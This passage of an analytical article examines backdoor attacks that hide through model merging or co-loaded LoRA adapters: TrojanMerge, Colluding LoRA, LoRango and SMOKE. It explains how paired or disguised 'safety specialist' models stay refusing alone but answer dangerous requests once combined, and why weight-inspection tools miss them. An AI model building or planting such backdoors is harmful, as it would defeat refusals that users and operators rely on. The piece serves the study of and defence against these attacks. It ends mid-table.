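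Tulu 3 is the clearest example of a constituent that carries half of the attack with little outward sign. Its rate of harmful answers rose by 1.2 points and its MMLU score fell by 5.3 points, changes that a busy tester might attribute to further fine-tuning. But the attack also needs its partner, the Llama 3 chat model, whose rate of harmful answers rose to 23.3%. None of the three families had two constituents that both kept their original safety and most of their original ability.

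To detect an altered model by its harmful-answer rate, a defender has to compare it with a clean model from the same family. A rate of 26% is alarming for a model derived from Llama 2 chat but unremarkable for one derived from Mistral, so a single threshold for all uploads would either miss the first or reject the second. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, would be a weaker signal, because it rose by only 6% to 17% in the altered constituents.

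The person doing the merge might also miss the damage by comparing the merged model only with the two downloaded models. In that comparison, the Llama merges look normal, with MMLU scores between those of their constituents, and the Mistral merge looks like a success, at 53.1% against 48.1% and 49.7%. The loss appears only in a comparison with the unaltered models. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* claims instead that merging adds to the loss of ability, but its own figures do not support this as a general rule. The Mistral merge lost 8.1 points compared with a clean merge, while its constituents had each lost more than 14.

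The paper does not explain how the researchers decided that an answer was harmful, and the method can affect the measured success rate. In tests of a different attack, Chen and colleagues generally found lower success rates when a language model judged the content of the answers than when they searched for keywords. A stricter judge might lower the figures for both the constituents and the merges, but it seems unlikely to close a gap as wide as 3% to 81%.

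### The settings decide how much harm appears

Li and colleagues repeated the attack with three other merging methods, DARE, TIES, and KnOTS. KnOTS first expresses the models' updates in a shared set of directions and then applies an existing merging method to the aligned parts.

| Merging method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |
| TIES | 66.0% | 88.1% | 83.1% |
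| DARE | 76.9% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| KnOTS | 60.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

These rates are close to the best the attacker could achieve, because where the paper does not specify a merging setting, the researchers tried combinations and kept the one that gave the most harmful answers. A real victim would choose settings for usefulness, and the attacker would have no control over that choice. The table is good evidence that none of the four methods blocks the attack by design, but weaker evidence of how often the attack would work on merges made by other people.

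The researchers also varied the settings one at a time, and the overall scaling factor had a large effect. This factor multiplies the weighted average of the task vectors, so a factor of 1 gives each of two equally weighted models a merging coefficient of 0.5. The attack was strongest at a factor of 1 in all three model families. It weakened at lower values, with a threshold near 0.6, and had little effect at 0.4 or below, where the Llama 3 merge gave harmful answers to 20.0% of requests. Even that rate may be partly due to the base model, which has had no safety training and makes up a larger share of the merge as the factor falls.

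The attack is weaker at low scaling factors because the factor also multiplies ΔW. At 0.4, the merged model receives only 40% of the change that removes refusals. The attack begins to work at 0.6, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.3 for each of two models. That is the usual choice for image models in the BadMerging study. If people who merge language models also chose 0.3, many of their merges would fall right at this threshold.

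The attack also needs the two models to count about equally. If the first has the weight *x* and the second 1 − *x*, the hidden part of the merge is

ΔW + (2*x* − 1)R

In an equal merge the remainder disappears. At *x* = 0.6, a fifth of it is left, and the Mistral merge still gave harmful answers to 84.8% of requests. At *x* = 0.9, four fifths of it is left, and the rate fell to 46.9%. Li and colleagues call this a collapse, but the rate is still almost twice that of a clean Mistral merge. A method that optimized the merge for safety avoided the attack only by giving nearly all the weight to one model.

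DARE disturbs the cancellation in another way, because it deletes shifts from each model independently. Where it deletes one model's shift and keeps the other's, the surviving part of R has nothing to cancel it. This happens to 32% of the weights at a deletion rate of either 20% or 80%, but DARE multiplies each surviving shift by 1.25 at the lower rate and by 5 at the higher one, so the uncancelled remainders are four times as large at 80%. The harmful change also survives intact at far fewer weights at the higher rate, since both shifts remain at only 4% of them, compared with 64% at the lower rate.

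This probably explains much of what happened to the Llama models. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 76.9% of requests at a deletion rate of 20%, while Llama 3's share fell to 14.2% at a rate of 80%. Mistral stayed above 63% at every rate, which the arithmetic doesn't explain. Its original models refused less firmly, so a rough version of the harmful change may have been enough. The researchers don't give MMLU scores for the merges made at high deletion rates, so it is unclear whether a victim would have found those merges useful enough to keep.

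TIES offered the least protection. When it kept only the largest 10% of the shifts in each model, the Llama 3 merge still gave harmful answers to 56.0% of requests, and keeping 50% raised this rate to 88.1%. The Mistral merge's rate stayed between 76% and 84%. Since TIES discards the smallest shifts first, the hidden changes must include many large ones. TIES evidently kept too little of the pattern in either remainder to keep the harmful change hidden.

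All of these merges combined exactly two models, both altered by the attacker. If a victim added one honest model and gave all three equal weight, the merged model would receive two thirds of ΔW. With two honest models, it would receive half. The scaling results suggest that the attack might survive the first case and fail in the second. But they probably overstate the attack's chances, because lowering the scaling factor brings in more of an untrained base model, while adding an honest chat model brings in more refusals. MergeBackdoor provides stronger evidence because it tested merges that included clean models.

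### Would anyone merge exactly the attacker's models?

In BadMerging, by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker needs to get only one model into the merge. MergeBackdoor and TrojanMerge require both models in a matched pair to end up in the same merge, and TrojanMerge also requires the victim to weight them about equally and not scale them down.

Li and colleagues maintain, without giving figures, that people usually merge just two models. They may well be right, but nobody seems to have counted how often both models come from the same source, which is what matters here.

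Publishing many interchangeable models would only partly solve the attacker's problem, because under TrojanMerge's equation, some pairs in any collection of three or more would not match exactly. Two models match exactly only if their remainders are opposite, and three remainders cannot all be opposite to one another unless they are all zero. Without a nonzero remainder, nothing hides a model's harmful change. This argument does not apply to MergeBackdoor, which has no such equation to satisfy.

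Posting a merging recipe would serve the attacker better, because it can specify the proportions as well as the models. Publishing the finished merge would be simpler, but it would go through the same checks as any other upload, and a TrojanMerge model that answers most dangerous requests would fail a basic one. Leaving the merge to the victim helps the attacker only if people test the uploaded models but not the merge.

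One attacker could easily supply every model that a company merges. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes separate models for the legal, sales and support departments, and the company accepts each after it passes a safety test. A year later, an engineer who has the three passing test reports merges the models to save on storage and running costs. The contractor has supplied every constituent without having to persuade anyone to download anything. Full control by the attacker is therefore quite a realistic assumption for such a company, and much more so than for a hobbyist choosing among thousands of public models.

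## Can two adapters be harmful only as a pair?

They can. In two attacks published in 2026, researchers built pairs of adapters that behave acceptably alone but misbehave when a user loads both. Colluding LoRA makes a chat model answer dangerous requests, and LoRango makes an image generator draw something the user did not ask for.

When people use adapters, the base model can come from a trusted developer while only the small adapter files come from strangers, and those files get little scrutiny. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users can download adapters and run them immediately, without institutional review. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of adapters on public hubs and describes users who deploy them after only a quick check.

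Many of these adapters are also badly made. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) tested 80 randomly chosen public adapters to see whether each one matched its declared base model and changed that model noticeably. Only 7.5% passed both checks. These checks don't test for security, so a backdoored adapter could pass them, and one made by a careful attacker would probably look better than most non-malicious adapters.

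Attackers do not need to tamper with both adapters. *LoRATK* (2024) merged a backdoored mathematics adapter with a clean coding adapter, and the merged model inserted the attacker's content in 80% of tests. This is a merge-surviving backdoor, however, because it was already active in the mathematics adapter. Adapters that are harmful only as a pair leave much less evidence in either file.

The attack requires someone to load both adapters, which may happen less often than the attack papers imply. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 68,195 records from an Alibaba image service in late 2024. About 22.3% of the records used an adapter, but only 1.6% used more than one. Among the 274 adapters that appeared at least ten times, only 68 of the 37,401 possible pairs recurred regularly, and 85.8% of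 the requests with several adapters used only those pairs. Two malicious adapters would therefore almost never be loaded together unless the attacker promoted them as a matching set, as Ding suggests in the Colluding LoRA paper. These figures come from a single image service, though, and people who run models on their own computers may combine adapters more freely.

### Loading adapters together is a kind of merge

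A LoRA adapter stores its change to a layer as two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA is the update. If x is the input to the layer, a model with two adapters active computes

W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x = (W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x

The left side describes co-loading, where the base weights stay unchanged and each adapter adds its own contribution to the layer's output. The right side describes merging by addition, which writes both updates into the weights. The two sides are equal apart from rounding errors, so an attack that works with co-loaded adapters should also work after such a merge, and vice versa.

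Co-loaded adapters remain separate files, and the user can switch either one off. But their combination exists only while the model is running, so there is no merged file to scan. A user can also fuse the adapters into the base weights and publish the result as a single model, as Hugging Face's *Merge LoRAs* explains. Anyone who downloads that model gets the harmful behavior without loading any adapters. Fusing several adapters is also harder to undo, because the user has to reload the original model.

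Some merging methods do more than add the updates. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes one, named "linear", that adds the thin matrices before multiplying them. With equal weights of 1, it gives

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two products mix one adapter's matrix with the other's and do not occur in co-loading. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with B₁ = 2, A₁ = 3, B₂ = 1 and A₂ = −4. Co-loading changes the weight by 6 − 4 = 2, while the linear method changes it by 3 × (−1) = −3. An attack prepared for co-loading could easily fail under the linear method. However, the same post advises people to start with another method, concatenation, which behaves as if both adapters were active, and both attacks were designed for that case.

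### Colluding LoRA removes refusals

*Colluding LoRA*, published in March 2026, applies the approach of MergeBackdoor to refusals. For each of three chat models, Ding trained two adapters at the same time, one for writing in the style of Shakespeare and one for mathematics. Training pursued three objectives:

- With only the style adapter active, the model performs the style task and refuses dangerous requests.
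- With only the mathematics adapter active, the model performs the mathematics task and refuses dangerous requests.
- With both active, the model answers dangerous requests and still responds normally to ordinary ones.

As in MergeBackdoor, every training update used all three objectives. Ding reports that looser schedules often failed because compliance is easier to learn than refusal, so the harmful objective overrode the other two. Loading the second adapter changes the model's behavior without any trigger in the prompt.

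The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers, as judged by a classifier made for HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests.

| Model | Requests | No adapter | Style only | Mathematics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | AdvBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.1% |
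| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | AdvBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | HarmBench | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

The HarmBench rows better indicate how the attack would work on new requests, because Ding trained the adapters on other requests from AdvBench. The AdvBench test also seems to have been small, perhaps as few as 56 requests, since all of its published percentages are multiples of 1/56. With 56 requests, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

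A second automated judge, LlamaGuard 3, gave the pairs much higher scores on HarmBench, between 90.4% and 95.3%. But it counted between 25.0% and 31.5% of the unmodified models' answers as unsafe. The increase over the unmodified models is 64 or 65 percentage points with LlamaGuard and 45 to 57 with the HarmBench classifier, so the two judges' measurements of the attack's effect are closer than their final scores.

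On their own, these adapters showed much less harm than TrojanMerge's constituents did. By either judge, no colluding adapter alone raised the rate by more than 3.1 points, and most lowered it. This is probably because Ding trained each part directly to behave well alone, as MergeBackdoor did.

The adapters also seem somewhat useful. On Llama 3, the style adapter reduced perplexity on Shakespearean text from 15.91 to 5.64, and the mathematics adapter reduced it on math problems from 3.49 to 2.03. Most of this gain remained when both were active. For all three models, MMLU scores stayed within 1.3 points of the base model's, whether one adapter was active or both. Lower perplexity is weaker evidence of usefulness than solving more problems, but people who download adapters may be used to modest gains. When Aharon and colleagues tested four public adapters that had passed their checks, only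 one of six comparisons with the base model showed a clear improvement, of one point.

### An honest adapter can look worse than a malicious one

Ding also checked whether the harm depends on the particular partner, by combining each of Llama 3's colluding adapters with an honest coding adapter. These are the results on HarmBench:

| Adapters active on Llama 3 8B | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| none | 5.6% |
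| coding (honest) | 16.0% |
| coding and style | 16.4% |
| coding and mathematics | 4.3% |
| style and mathematics (the colluding pair) | 60.5% |

Neither mismatched combination had a rate close to the colluding pair's, which is good evidence that ordinary combining does not trigger the attack. The combination with the mathematics adapter had a lower rate than the base model. The combination with the style adapter did not, although that adapter's rate was only 0.9% alone, so training an adapter to refuse does not ensure that a combination containing it will refuse.

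The honest coding adapter nearly tripled the rate of harmful answers, from the base model's 5.6% to 16%, while both malicious adapters reduced it. A repository that rejected adapters for weakening refusals would have removed the honest one and kept the two malicious ones. The base model's rate is also the wrong standard for judging a combination, because an innocent adapter can raise the rate to 16%. A rate of 60% is hard to explain that way, but with only one honest adapter and one model in the test, it is unclear how much higher an innocent rate could go.

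Tools that inspect weights did little better than a refusal test. PEFTGuard, a classifier trained to recognize backdoored adapters, labeled both of Llama 3's colluding adapters benign, and its training data contained nothing like them. SafeLoRA compares an adapter's update with the difference between a model that has had safety training and one that hasn't. The colluding adapters mostly scored between a benign adapter and a harmful one, but the scores were too close to tell the adapters apart reliably.

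The probabilities behind the model's answers may be a better signal. When Ding gradually increased the strength of each adapter alone, harmful answers became more probable, although refusal remained more likely. Each adapter apparently moves the model part of the way toward compliance. A tester who measured the probability of a harmful answer, instead of only reading the model's answer, might notice this movement. But the honest coding adapter presumably causes some movement too, so the test could produce many false alarms.

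Ding trained and tested the pair at full strength, which many users would avoid. Aharon and colleagues found that adding four benign adapters at full strength reduced Llama 3.1's score from 70.7% to 60.3% on a mathematics test and from 62.8% to 44.5% on a coding test. Halving the adapters' strength restored the mathematics score to 70.5% and recovered much of the lost coding score. A user who did the same would also halve the strength of the colluding adapters. Ding's plots suggest that the attack still works after small changes in strength, but halving is a large change and could plausibly disable it.

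An attacker has little reason to split the harm among more than two adapters, because the extra adapters bring little benefit and the user would have to load every one. On Llama 3, a single adapter trained openly to comply gave harmful answers to 52.5% of requests. Two colluding adapters averaged 1.3% alone and reached 60.5% together. Three averaged 0.6% alone and reached 65.4% together, and a fourth made almost no difference.

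### LoRango uses one adapter as the trigger for the other

*LoRango* (September 2026) attacks diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. People often add adapters to these models to get a particular subject, style or material. *LoRango* takes ordinary adapters of this kind and adds a hidden part to each. One adapter in a pair is called the Signature and the other the Payload.

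The Signature adds a faint pattern, or code, to the numbers that the model passes between its layers. The code has very little effect on the image. The Payload contains the attacker's change to the image, but in two opposing branches that cancel each other. In simplified form, its hidden contribution is

u × [φ(b + δ) − φ(b)]

Here u is the change the attacker wants, b is the level at which both branches normally operate, and φ is a curved function already built into the model. The quantity δ measures how well the code in the model's layers matches the one the Payload is built to detect. Without the Signature, δ is zero and the two terms cancel. The matching Signature makes δ large, so one branch outweighs the other and the difference alters the image. The codes of different pairs have little in common, so the wrong Signature leaves δ close to zero.

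LoRango reverses the earlier example of masks that cancel in the merge. Its cancellation takes place inside one adapter, and loading the partner adapter breaks it.

The partner is therefore the trigger, like a patch or a phrase in an ordinary backdoor. Testing the Payload alone should reveal almost nothing, even with every possible prompt, because the trigger is in another file. Both files are ordinary adapters that work with standard software, and the attack doesn't require any change to the user's prompt.

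The researchers built pairs that changed the subject, the overall style, the material or the structure of an image. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, another AI model, to judge whether each image showed the attacker's change. SD v1.5, SDXL, SD3 and FLUX are publicly available image models, and RealVisXL is a variant of SDXL.

| Condition | Images per result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair on SD v1.5 | 3,000 | 97.9% |
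| Matched pair on SDXL | 3,000 | 98.7% |
| One malicious adapter alone, on either model | 3,000 | 2.8% to 4.6% |
| Matched pair with four unrelated adapters | 100 | 87% to 99% |
| SDXL pair moved to RealVisXL without retraining | 100 | 95% to 100% |
| Matched pair with different image settings | 100 | 81% to 99% |
| Matched pair on SD3 | 20 | 95% |
| Matched pair on FLUX | 20 | 80% |

The malicious adapters sometimes produced the attacker's change even when used alone. The lowest rate was 2.8%, or about 84 altered images out of 3,000, while the benign versions never produced the change. But a user who sees three odd pictures in a hundred is unlikely to suspect an attack, since image generators make mistakes anyway. The malicious adapters otherwise differed little from the benign ones. With the same prompt and starting noise, a malicious adapter produced nearly the same image as its benign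 version.

That similarity depends on the cancellation. When the researchers removed the part of the mechanism that suppresses leftover effects on the image, the matched pair still succeeded in 97% of cases. But images made with one adapter alone differed from the benign ones about 14 times as much as before, measured by mean squared error. Without this part, the attack could work almost as well, but it would be much easier to notice.

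The researchers tested mismatched pairs more thoroughly than Ding did. They made four pairs and tried each Signature with every Payload that did not belong to it. The attacker's change appeared in 6 of 1,200 cases, or 0.5%. With eight pairs, it appeared in none of 5,600 cases, although the adapters in this larger set altered the image more when used alone. The change would therefore almost never appear unless a user loaded the exact partner, even if they loaded another malicious Signature instead.

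The attack still worked with four unrelated adapters present, probably because co-loading at full strength, unlike averaging, adds the honest updates without shrinking the malicious ones. Of the four malicious pairs, the one that changes style was the most sensitive, and its success rate fell from 98% to 87%.

The evidence for other kinds of image model is thin. The results for SD3 and FLUX rest on 20 images each, so the 80% on FLUX means 16 images. The attack was also less reliable when the target was disturbing or sexual content. The researchers combined their four kinds of change with six categories of such content, including nudity, gore and self-harm, and 17 of the 24 combinations reached the 80% threshold the researchers had set.

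### Who has to be fooled?

Both attacks have to get past the repository's checks, and then one person has to choose both adapters. With Colluding LoRA, that person is most likely an operator who offers the model to others, since somebody who privately wanted a chatbot without refusals could download an uncensored one. The operator may not notice the problem for a long time, because the combined model answers ordinary questions normally and fails only when someone makes a dangerous request.

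The victim of LoRango is the person making the images, and the change appears in almost every image. An unwanted style might be mistaken for a quirk of the adapters, but most people would immediately notice a different subject or a violent scene, so LoRango is a poor way to do lasting damage to someone who looks at the output. A service that generates images automatically, with nobody checking them, would be more vulnerable.

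Neither attack requires a trigger in the prompt, so testing the actual combination should expose either one. Someone who fuses adapters into one model can run that test before publishing it. Testing is harder for a service that lets customers pick their own adapters, because there are too many combinations to test in advance and a customer may create one that nobody has tried.

Even after the harm appears, users can easily mistake its cause. Removing either adapter stops the harm, and each works well with other adapters, so the two seem merely incompatible, which is fairly common among benign adapters.

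## Can one supplied model be enough when its partners are honest and unknown?

MergeBackdoor, TrojanMerge and Colluding LoRA all fail if the victim uses only one of the attacker's files. SMOKE, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, needs only one. The attacker uploads a language model that refuses dangerous requests, whether or not they contain a trigger. Once someone merges it with honest models, the merged model answers dangerous requests that contain the trigger. In the main tests, the malicious models gave no harmful answers before merging, while the merged models answered 86% to 96% of triggered requests.

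The attacker has to know which base model the victim's fine-tunes come from, but not which fine-tunes the victim will merge or how. Many public fine-tunes descend from a few popular base models, so it isn't hard for the attacker to make a good guess.

### A safety specialist as the disguise

The attacker presents the model as a safety specialist that reliably refuses dangerous requests. In Chen and colleagues' scenario, a platform checks the upload for backdoors, finds none and publishes it. The victim is a developer who wants a safer model and adds this one to a merge to strengthen the refusals.

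Posing as a safety model makes the attacker's job easier because refusing harmful requests both demonstrates the advertised skill and hides the malicious behavior. A malicious coding model would have to write good code as well as hide a backdoor.

The table shows the Llama version's scores on tests of coding, knowledge in 20 languages, and safety. The safety score is the share of HarmBench requests without the trigger that a language-model judge rated as safely handled.

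| Llama-3.1-8B model | Coding | Multilingual | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.4% | 56.8% | 71.3% |
| Malicious safety specialist | 60.1% | 49.8% | 100.0% |
| Merge of a coding and a multilingual model | 78.3% | 54.4% | 73.8% |
| The same merge with the malicious model added | 71.6% | 53.2% | 83.3% |

The developer gets the advertised safety gain of 9.6 percentage points, but the coding score falls by 6.7 points, three quarters of what the honest merge had gained over the base model. A developer who cares mainly about coding would probably drop the specialist. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses partly to training that focused on refusals. They did not test an honest safety specialist, so it is unclear how much of the losses comes from the backdoor.

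### Why honest partners should have stopped it

Researchers had already proposed merging with honest models as a defense against backdoors. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) merged a backdoored film-review classifier with honest sentiment classifiers trained on other data. The attack success rate fell, and adding more honest models lowered it further. The defense also worked with pairs of public models whose training data the researchers did not know.

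Averaging several models shrinks each one's contribution, and the honest partners' task vectors may also interfere with the backdoor, especially if they include safety training.

SMOKE's main tests remove the first obstacle, because they add every task vector with a coefficient of 1. Let Wₐ be the weights of the attacker's model and τₐ its task vector. Everything that a merge does to the attacker's model can then be written as a single shift ν, so that the merged weights are Wₐ + ν. If all the task vectors have the same coefficient λ, Task Arithmetic gives

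ν = (λ − 1)τₐ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

where τ₁ to τₙ belong to the honest partners. At λ = 1 the first term vanishes, and the merge simply adds the partners to the complete malicious model. At λ = 0.25 the first term takes away three quarters of the attacker's own change.

Even at λ = 1, interference can defeat an ordinary backdoor. Chen and colleagues changed Merge Hijacking, the merge-surviving attack by Yuan and colleagues, so that its trigger produced harmful answers instead of a fixed output. With one honest partner, the merged Llama model answered 93.3% of triggered requests under Task Arithmetic and 72.5% under DARE. Adding a second partner reduced these rates to 6.7% and 5.0%, but made almost no difference under TIES. SMOKE's rates rose slightly under all three methods with the second partner, so the high coefficient alone does not explain its success.

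### Preparing for the most difficult merge

Let x be a dangerous request and x* the same request with the trigger. Let S be a loss that is small when a model refuses, and H a loss that is small when it gives the harmful answer. In simplified form, the attacker wants to minimize

S(Wₐ, x) + S(Wₐ, x*) + S(Wₐ + ν, x) + H(Wₐ + ν, x*)

The first two terms make the uploaded model refuse dangerous requests with or without the trigger. The third makes the merged model refuse dangerous requests that lack the trigger, and the fourth makes it answer those that contain it.

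MergeBackdoor has a similar objective, but Wang and colleagues could calculate the merged model because they held all the relevant constituents. A SMOKE attacker doesn't know ν and has to invent it. Each round of training therefore has two levels:

- The inner step starts with a random shift and adjusts it to make the backdoor as hard to trigger as possible, by increasing H(Wₐ + ν, x*).
- The outer step keeps that shift fixed and changes Wₐ to reduce the four-part total above.

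The next round begins with a new random shift. If the backdoor keeps working under shifts chosen to suppress it, the attacker can hope it will also work when merged with the model of an honest partner, who never tried to suppress it.

The simulated shifts have low rank, like a LoRA update. Chen and colleagues chose this form because the changes made by fine-tuning are often approximately low-rank.

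Both features were necessary in tests on Llama with two honest partners. When the researchers skipped the inner adjustment and used only random shifts, the merged models answered at most 12.5% of triggered requests. When the researchers allowed full-rank shifts, training failed and the merged models answered none. In tests that varied the rank, the merged models answered 93% to 96% of triggered requests across a range of moderate ranks, 15% and 48% at the two lowest, and none at the highest. The failures at high rank show that unrestricted shifts disrupt training, but they are not evidence that real partners differ from the base model in a low-rank way.

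The paper is inconsistent about the inner step. In its equations, the shift makes the harmful answer to a triggered request less likely. In its implementation notes, the shift is trained on refusals of requests without the trigger, to imitate another model's safety training. A shift that strengthens ordinary refusals may not be the one that best suppresses the backdoor. If the researchers followed the notes, SMOKE prepares the backdoor for safety-trained partners in general rather than for the worst case.

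In RogueMerge, Zhang and colleagues independently developed much the same approach as SMOKE. They treat the honest partners as bounded noise and look for a malicious task vector that works under the worst noise within that bound. They also vary the vector's coefficient during the simulation, which SMOKE does not do explicitly. But RogueMerge has no counterpart to SMOKE's first two terms.

### Theorem 1 and the edge of the safe region

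Chen and colleagues support the attack with two theorems. The first concerns the safe region, defined here as the weights for which the refusal loss on triggered requests stays below a threshold. According to Theorem 1, suitable malicious models exist and all lie within ρ (rho) of the region's edge, where ρ is the length of the largest shift that a merge can cause.

The claim about distance has a short, correct proof. If the nearest edge were farther away than ρ, a shift of at most ρ could not reach it, so the merged model would still be safe. A successful attack must therefore start within ρ of an edge.

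The same is true of any model that loses its safety in a merge, including by accident. Being within ρ is necessary for the attack but doesn't make a model vulnerable, because the merge may move it in another direction. Because ρ can be large, being within it doesn't make the model fragile either, though Chen and colleagues suggest it does. They did not measure either distance, so the theorem cannot help anyone identify a malicious upload.

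The proof that such models exist has a gap. It assumes a point b on the edge of the safe region where ν points outward, so a small step from b along ν leaves the region. The attacker's model is slightly inside, at b − tν for some small t, and the merge moves it to b + (1 − t)ν. The proof assumes this new point is unsafe, but it is almost a full shift beyond b, and the outward direction of ν guarantees only that a small step is unsafe. The line could have re-entered the safe region by then. If safe and unsafe stretches alternated along the line with a period equal to the shift, the merge would move every safe model on the line to another safe one.

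A shorter shift in the same direction repairs the proof, since the theorem allows any length up to ρ. The repaired result is nearly obvious, because if a region has an edge that can be crossed, some points inside it are a small step from the outside. SMOKE needs much more than this, because one model has to cross the edge under the shifts caused by many different partners. The theorem also covers only triggered requests, which are half of the attacker's goals, and a merged model that responded to the trigger with gibberish would count as unsafe too.

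The experiments suggest that the malicious model behaves safely only within a small region of weight space. Nearly all the surrounding weights would produce a model that obeys the trigger, so the direction in which the partners moved the weights would hardly matter. Consistent with this, rounding the Llama model's weights to 8 bits also activated the backdoor (though it destroyed most ordinary refusals as well), and so did further training of the Qwen model on refusals. A light fine-tune of the Llama model on ordinary data did not, so the safe region, if it exists, is large enough to allow some changes to the weights.

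### Theorem 2 and partners nobody has seen

Theorem 2 is meant to explain why the backdoor works with unfamiliar partners. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on the harmful answer after a merge satisfies

E[H] ≤ ε + O(Lρ√(r log d / K)) + O(√(log(1/δ) / K))

K is the number of simulated shifts used in training, and ε is an upper limit on the loss under any of them. L is an upper limit on how quickly the loss can change as the weights change, r is the rank of the shifts, and d is the number of weights in the model. O(…) omits constant factors.

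If the bound held, it would favor the attacker. The logarithm of d is only about 23 for a model with 8 billion weights, so the model's size would hardly increase the number of simulated shifts needed.

The paper's derivation does not lead to this bound. It counts how many low-rank shifts are needed to approximate all the others, and finds that the logarithm of this count grows with r × d. The standard next step gives a term proportional to √(rd / K). The appendix instead has √(r log d / K), and cites a bound on norms as the reason without showing how the change follows. If d is 8 billion weights, the standard term is about 19,000 times larger. The appendix seems to use d here for the width of a weight matrix, but even with a width of 4,096, the standard term is about 22 times larger.

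The proof has a deeper problem. The attacker trains the model on the simulated shifts, so a guarantee for new shifts must account for all the models this training could have produced, but the proof accounts for the variety of the shifts instead. It also treats the simulated shifts as independent samples, although each one is adjusted against the current version of the model.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated shifts are distributed differently from those real partners produce. They argue that real shifts must be easier for the attacker because nobody designed them to suppress the backdoor, which is reasonable but unproven. A real merge can also scale down the attacker's own task vector, which produces a shift quite unlike the simulated ones and defeats the attack when enough models are averaged. The researchers call their analysis preliminary, and the case for SMOKE rests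 on its experiments.

### How well did it work?

The researchers made one malicious model from each of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B. They merged each with one or two honest fine-tunes of the same base, using Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE. For Llama and Gemma, the partners were a coding model and a multilingual model, and for Qwen they were two public fine-tunes. The tests used 120 AdvBench requests held out from training.

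On its own, no malicious model answered any of the 120 requests, with or without the trigger. The original Llama model answered 8.3% without the trigger and 10.0% with it, so the malicious version looked safer than the model it came from. Zero answers in 120 requests is compatible with a true answer rate of up to about 2.5%.

The next table gives the merged models' harmful answers, with ranges covering the three merging methods. Keyword scoring counts an answer as harmful if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The judge, GPT-5.4, looked for substantive harmful content.

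| Merge | Keywords, no trigger | Keywords, trigger | Judge, no trigger | Judge, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one partner | 8.3–16.7% | 90.8–92.5% | 10.8–18.3% | 75.8–80.8% |
| Llama, two partners | 15.8–17.5% | 93.3–94.2% | 10.0–15.8% | 77.5–80.8% |
| Gemma, one partner | 2.5–4.2% | 85.8–87.5% | 1.7–33.3% | 71.7–82.5% |
| Gemma, two partners | 3.3–4.2% | 87.5–89.2% | 2.5–31.7% | 73.3–83.3% |
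| Qwen, one partner | 0% | 95.0–95.8% | 0% | 83.3–85.8% |
| Qwen, two partners | 0% | 93.3–95.0% | 0% | 81.7–84.2% |

The trigger makes a large difference in every merge under either scoring method. The judge's lower figures are probably more accurate, because keyword scoring counts a response as a success even if it promises help but gives none.

Keyword scoring can also miss harm. When the researchers merged Gemma with one partner using TIES, keyword scoring flagged 5 of the 120 answers to untriggered requests as harmful, while the judge flagged 40. The list of refusal phrases includes ordinary words such as "cannot" and "never", so a harmful answer containing one counts as a refusal, which may explain the gap. The judge's 33% rate on untriggered requests does not fit the paper's description of merged models as keeping their general safety.

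The attack was most dangerous on Qwen, whose merges refused every request without the trigger. It was less well hidden in the Llama merges, which answered up to 17.5% of untriggered AdvBench requests, compared with 2.5% for the clean merges. On untriggered HarmBench requests, however, adding the malicious model to the Llama merge reduced the share of answers the judge scored as unsafe from 26.3% to 16.7%. A developer could therefore conclude that the malicious model made the merge safer or less safe, depending on which benchmark they used.

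The clean merges are an imperfect comparison because the researchers replaced the malicious model with the base model, whose task vector is zero. With one partner and a coefficient of 1, Task Arithmetic therefore returns the honest partner unchanged. An honest safety specialist would have been a better substitute, since it would show whether adding such a model at full strength can itself disrupt refusals.

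The backdoor worked with different triggers and different sets of requests. On Llama with one partner, a single-word trigger and a longer one gave rates of 87% to 93% by keyword scoring. On HarmBench and another collection, MaliciousInstruct, the rates were 94% to 99%.

The DARE results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the implementation notes describe removing the smallest 20% of the values instead of deleting values at random. That barely changes a task vector, so, as expected, DARE's results closely match Task Arithmetic's. TIES was a harder test, because the researchers apparently set it to discard the smallest 80%.

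No earlier attack had tried to do what SMOKE does, so the researchers built their own baseline. They took the adapted version of Merge Hijacking and briefly trained it on refusals to hide the backdoor. The backdoor remained visible in the uploaded models, with Llama answering 48.3% of triggered requests and Gemma 35.0%, and no merged model answered more than 46.7%. On Qwen, the backdoor had already stopped working before the hiding stage. The comparison is good evidence that an attacker can't hide an ordinary backdoor just by training the model on refusals, but it doesn't show that SMOKE beats a strong competitor.

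Many likely merges remain untested. All the partners came from the same base as the malicious model, and no model had more than 9 billion weights. None of the partners in the main tests was an honest safety specialist, which might suppress the backdoor more effectively than a coding model. The malicious model was disguised only as a safety model. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication as of October 2026.

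### More partners and smaller coefficients

Chen and colleagues tested larger merges on Qwen, with up to six honest partners. The right-hand column comes from a separate experiment, apparently with the same models, where each of N models has a coefficient of 1/N. All the figures use keyword scoring.

| Models merged, including the attacker's | Coefficient 1, no trigger | Coefficient 1, trigger | Coefficient 1/N, trigger |
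|---|---|---|---|
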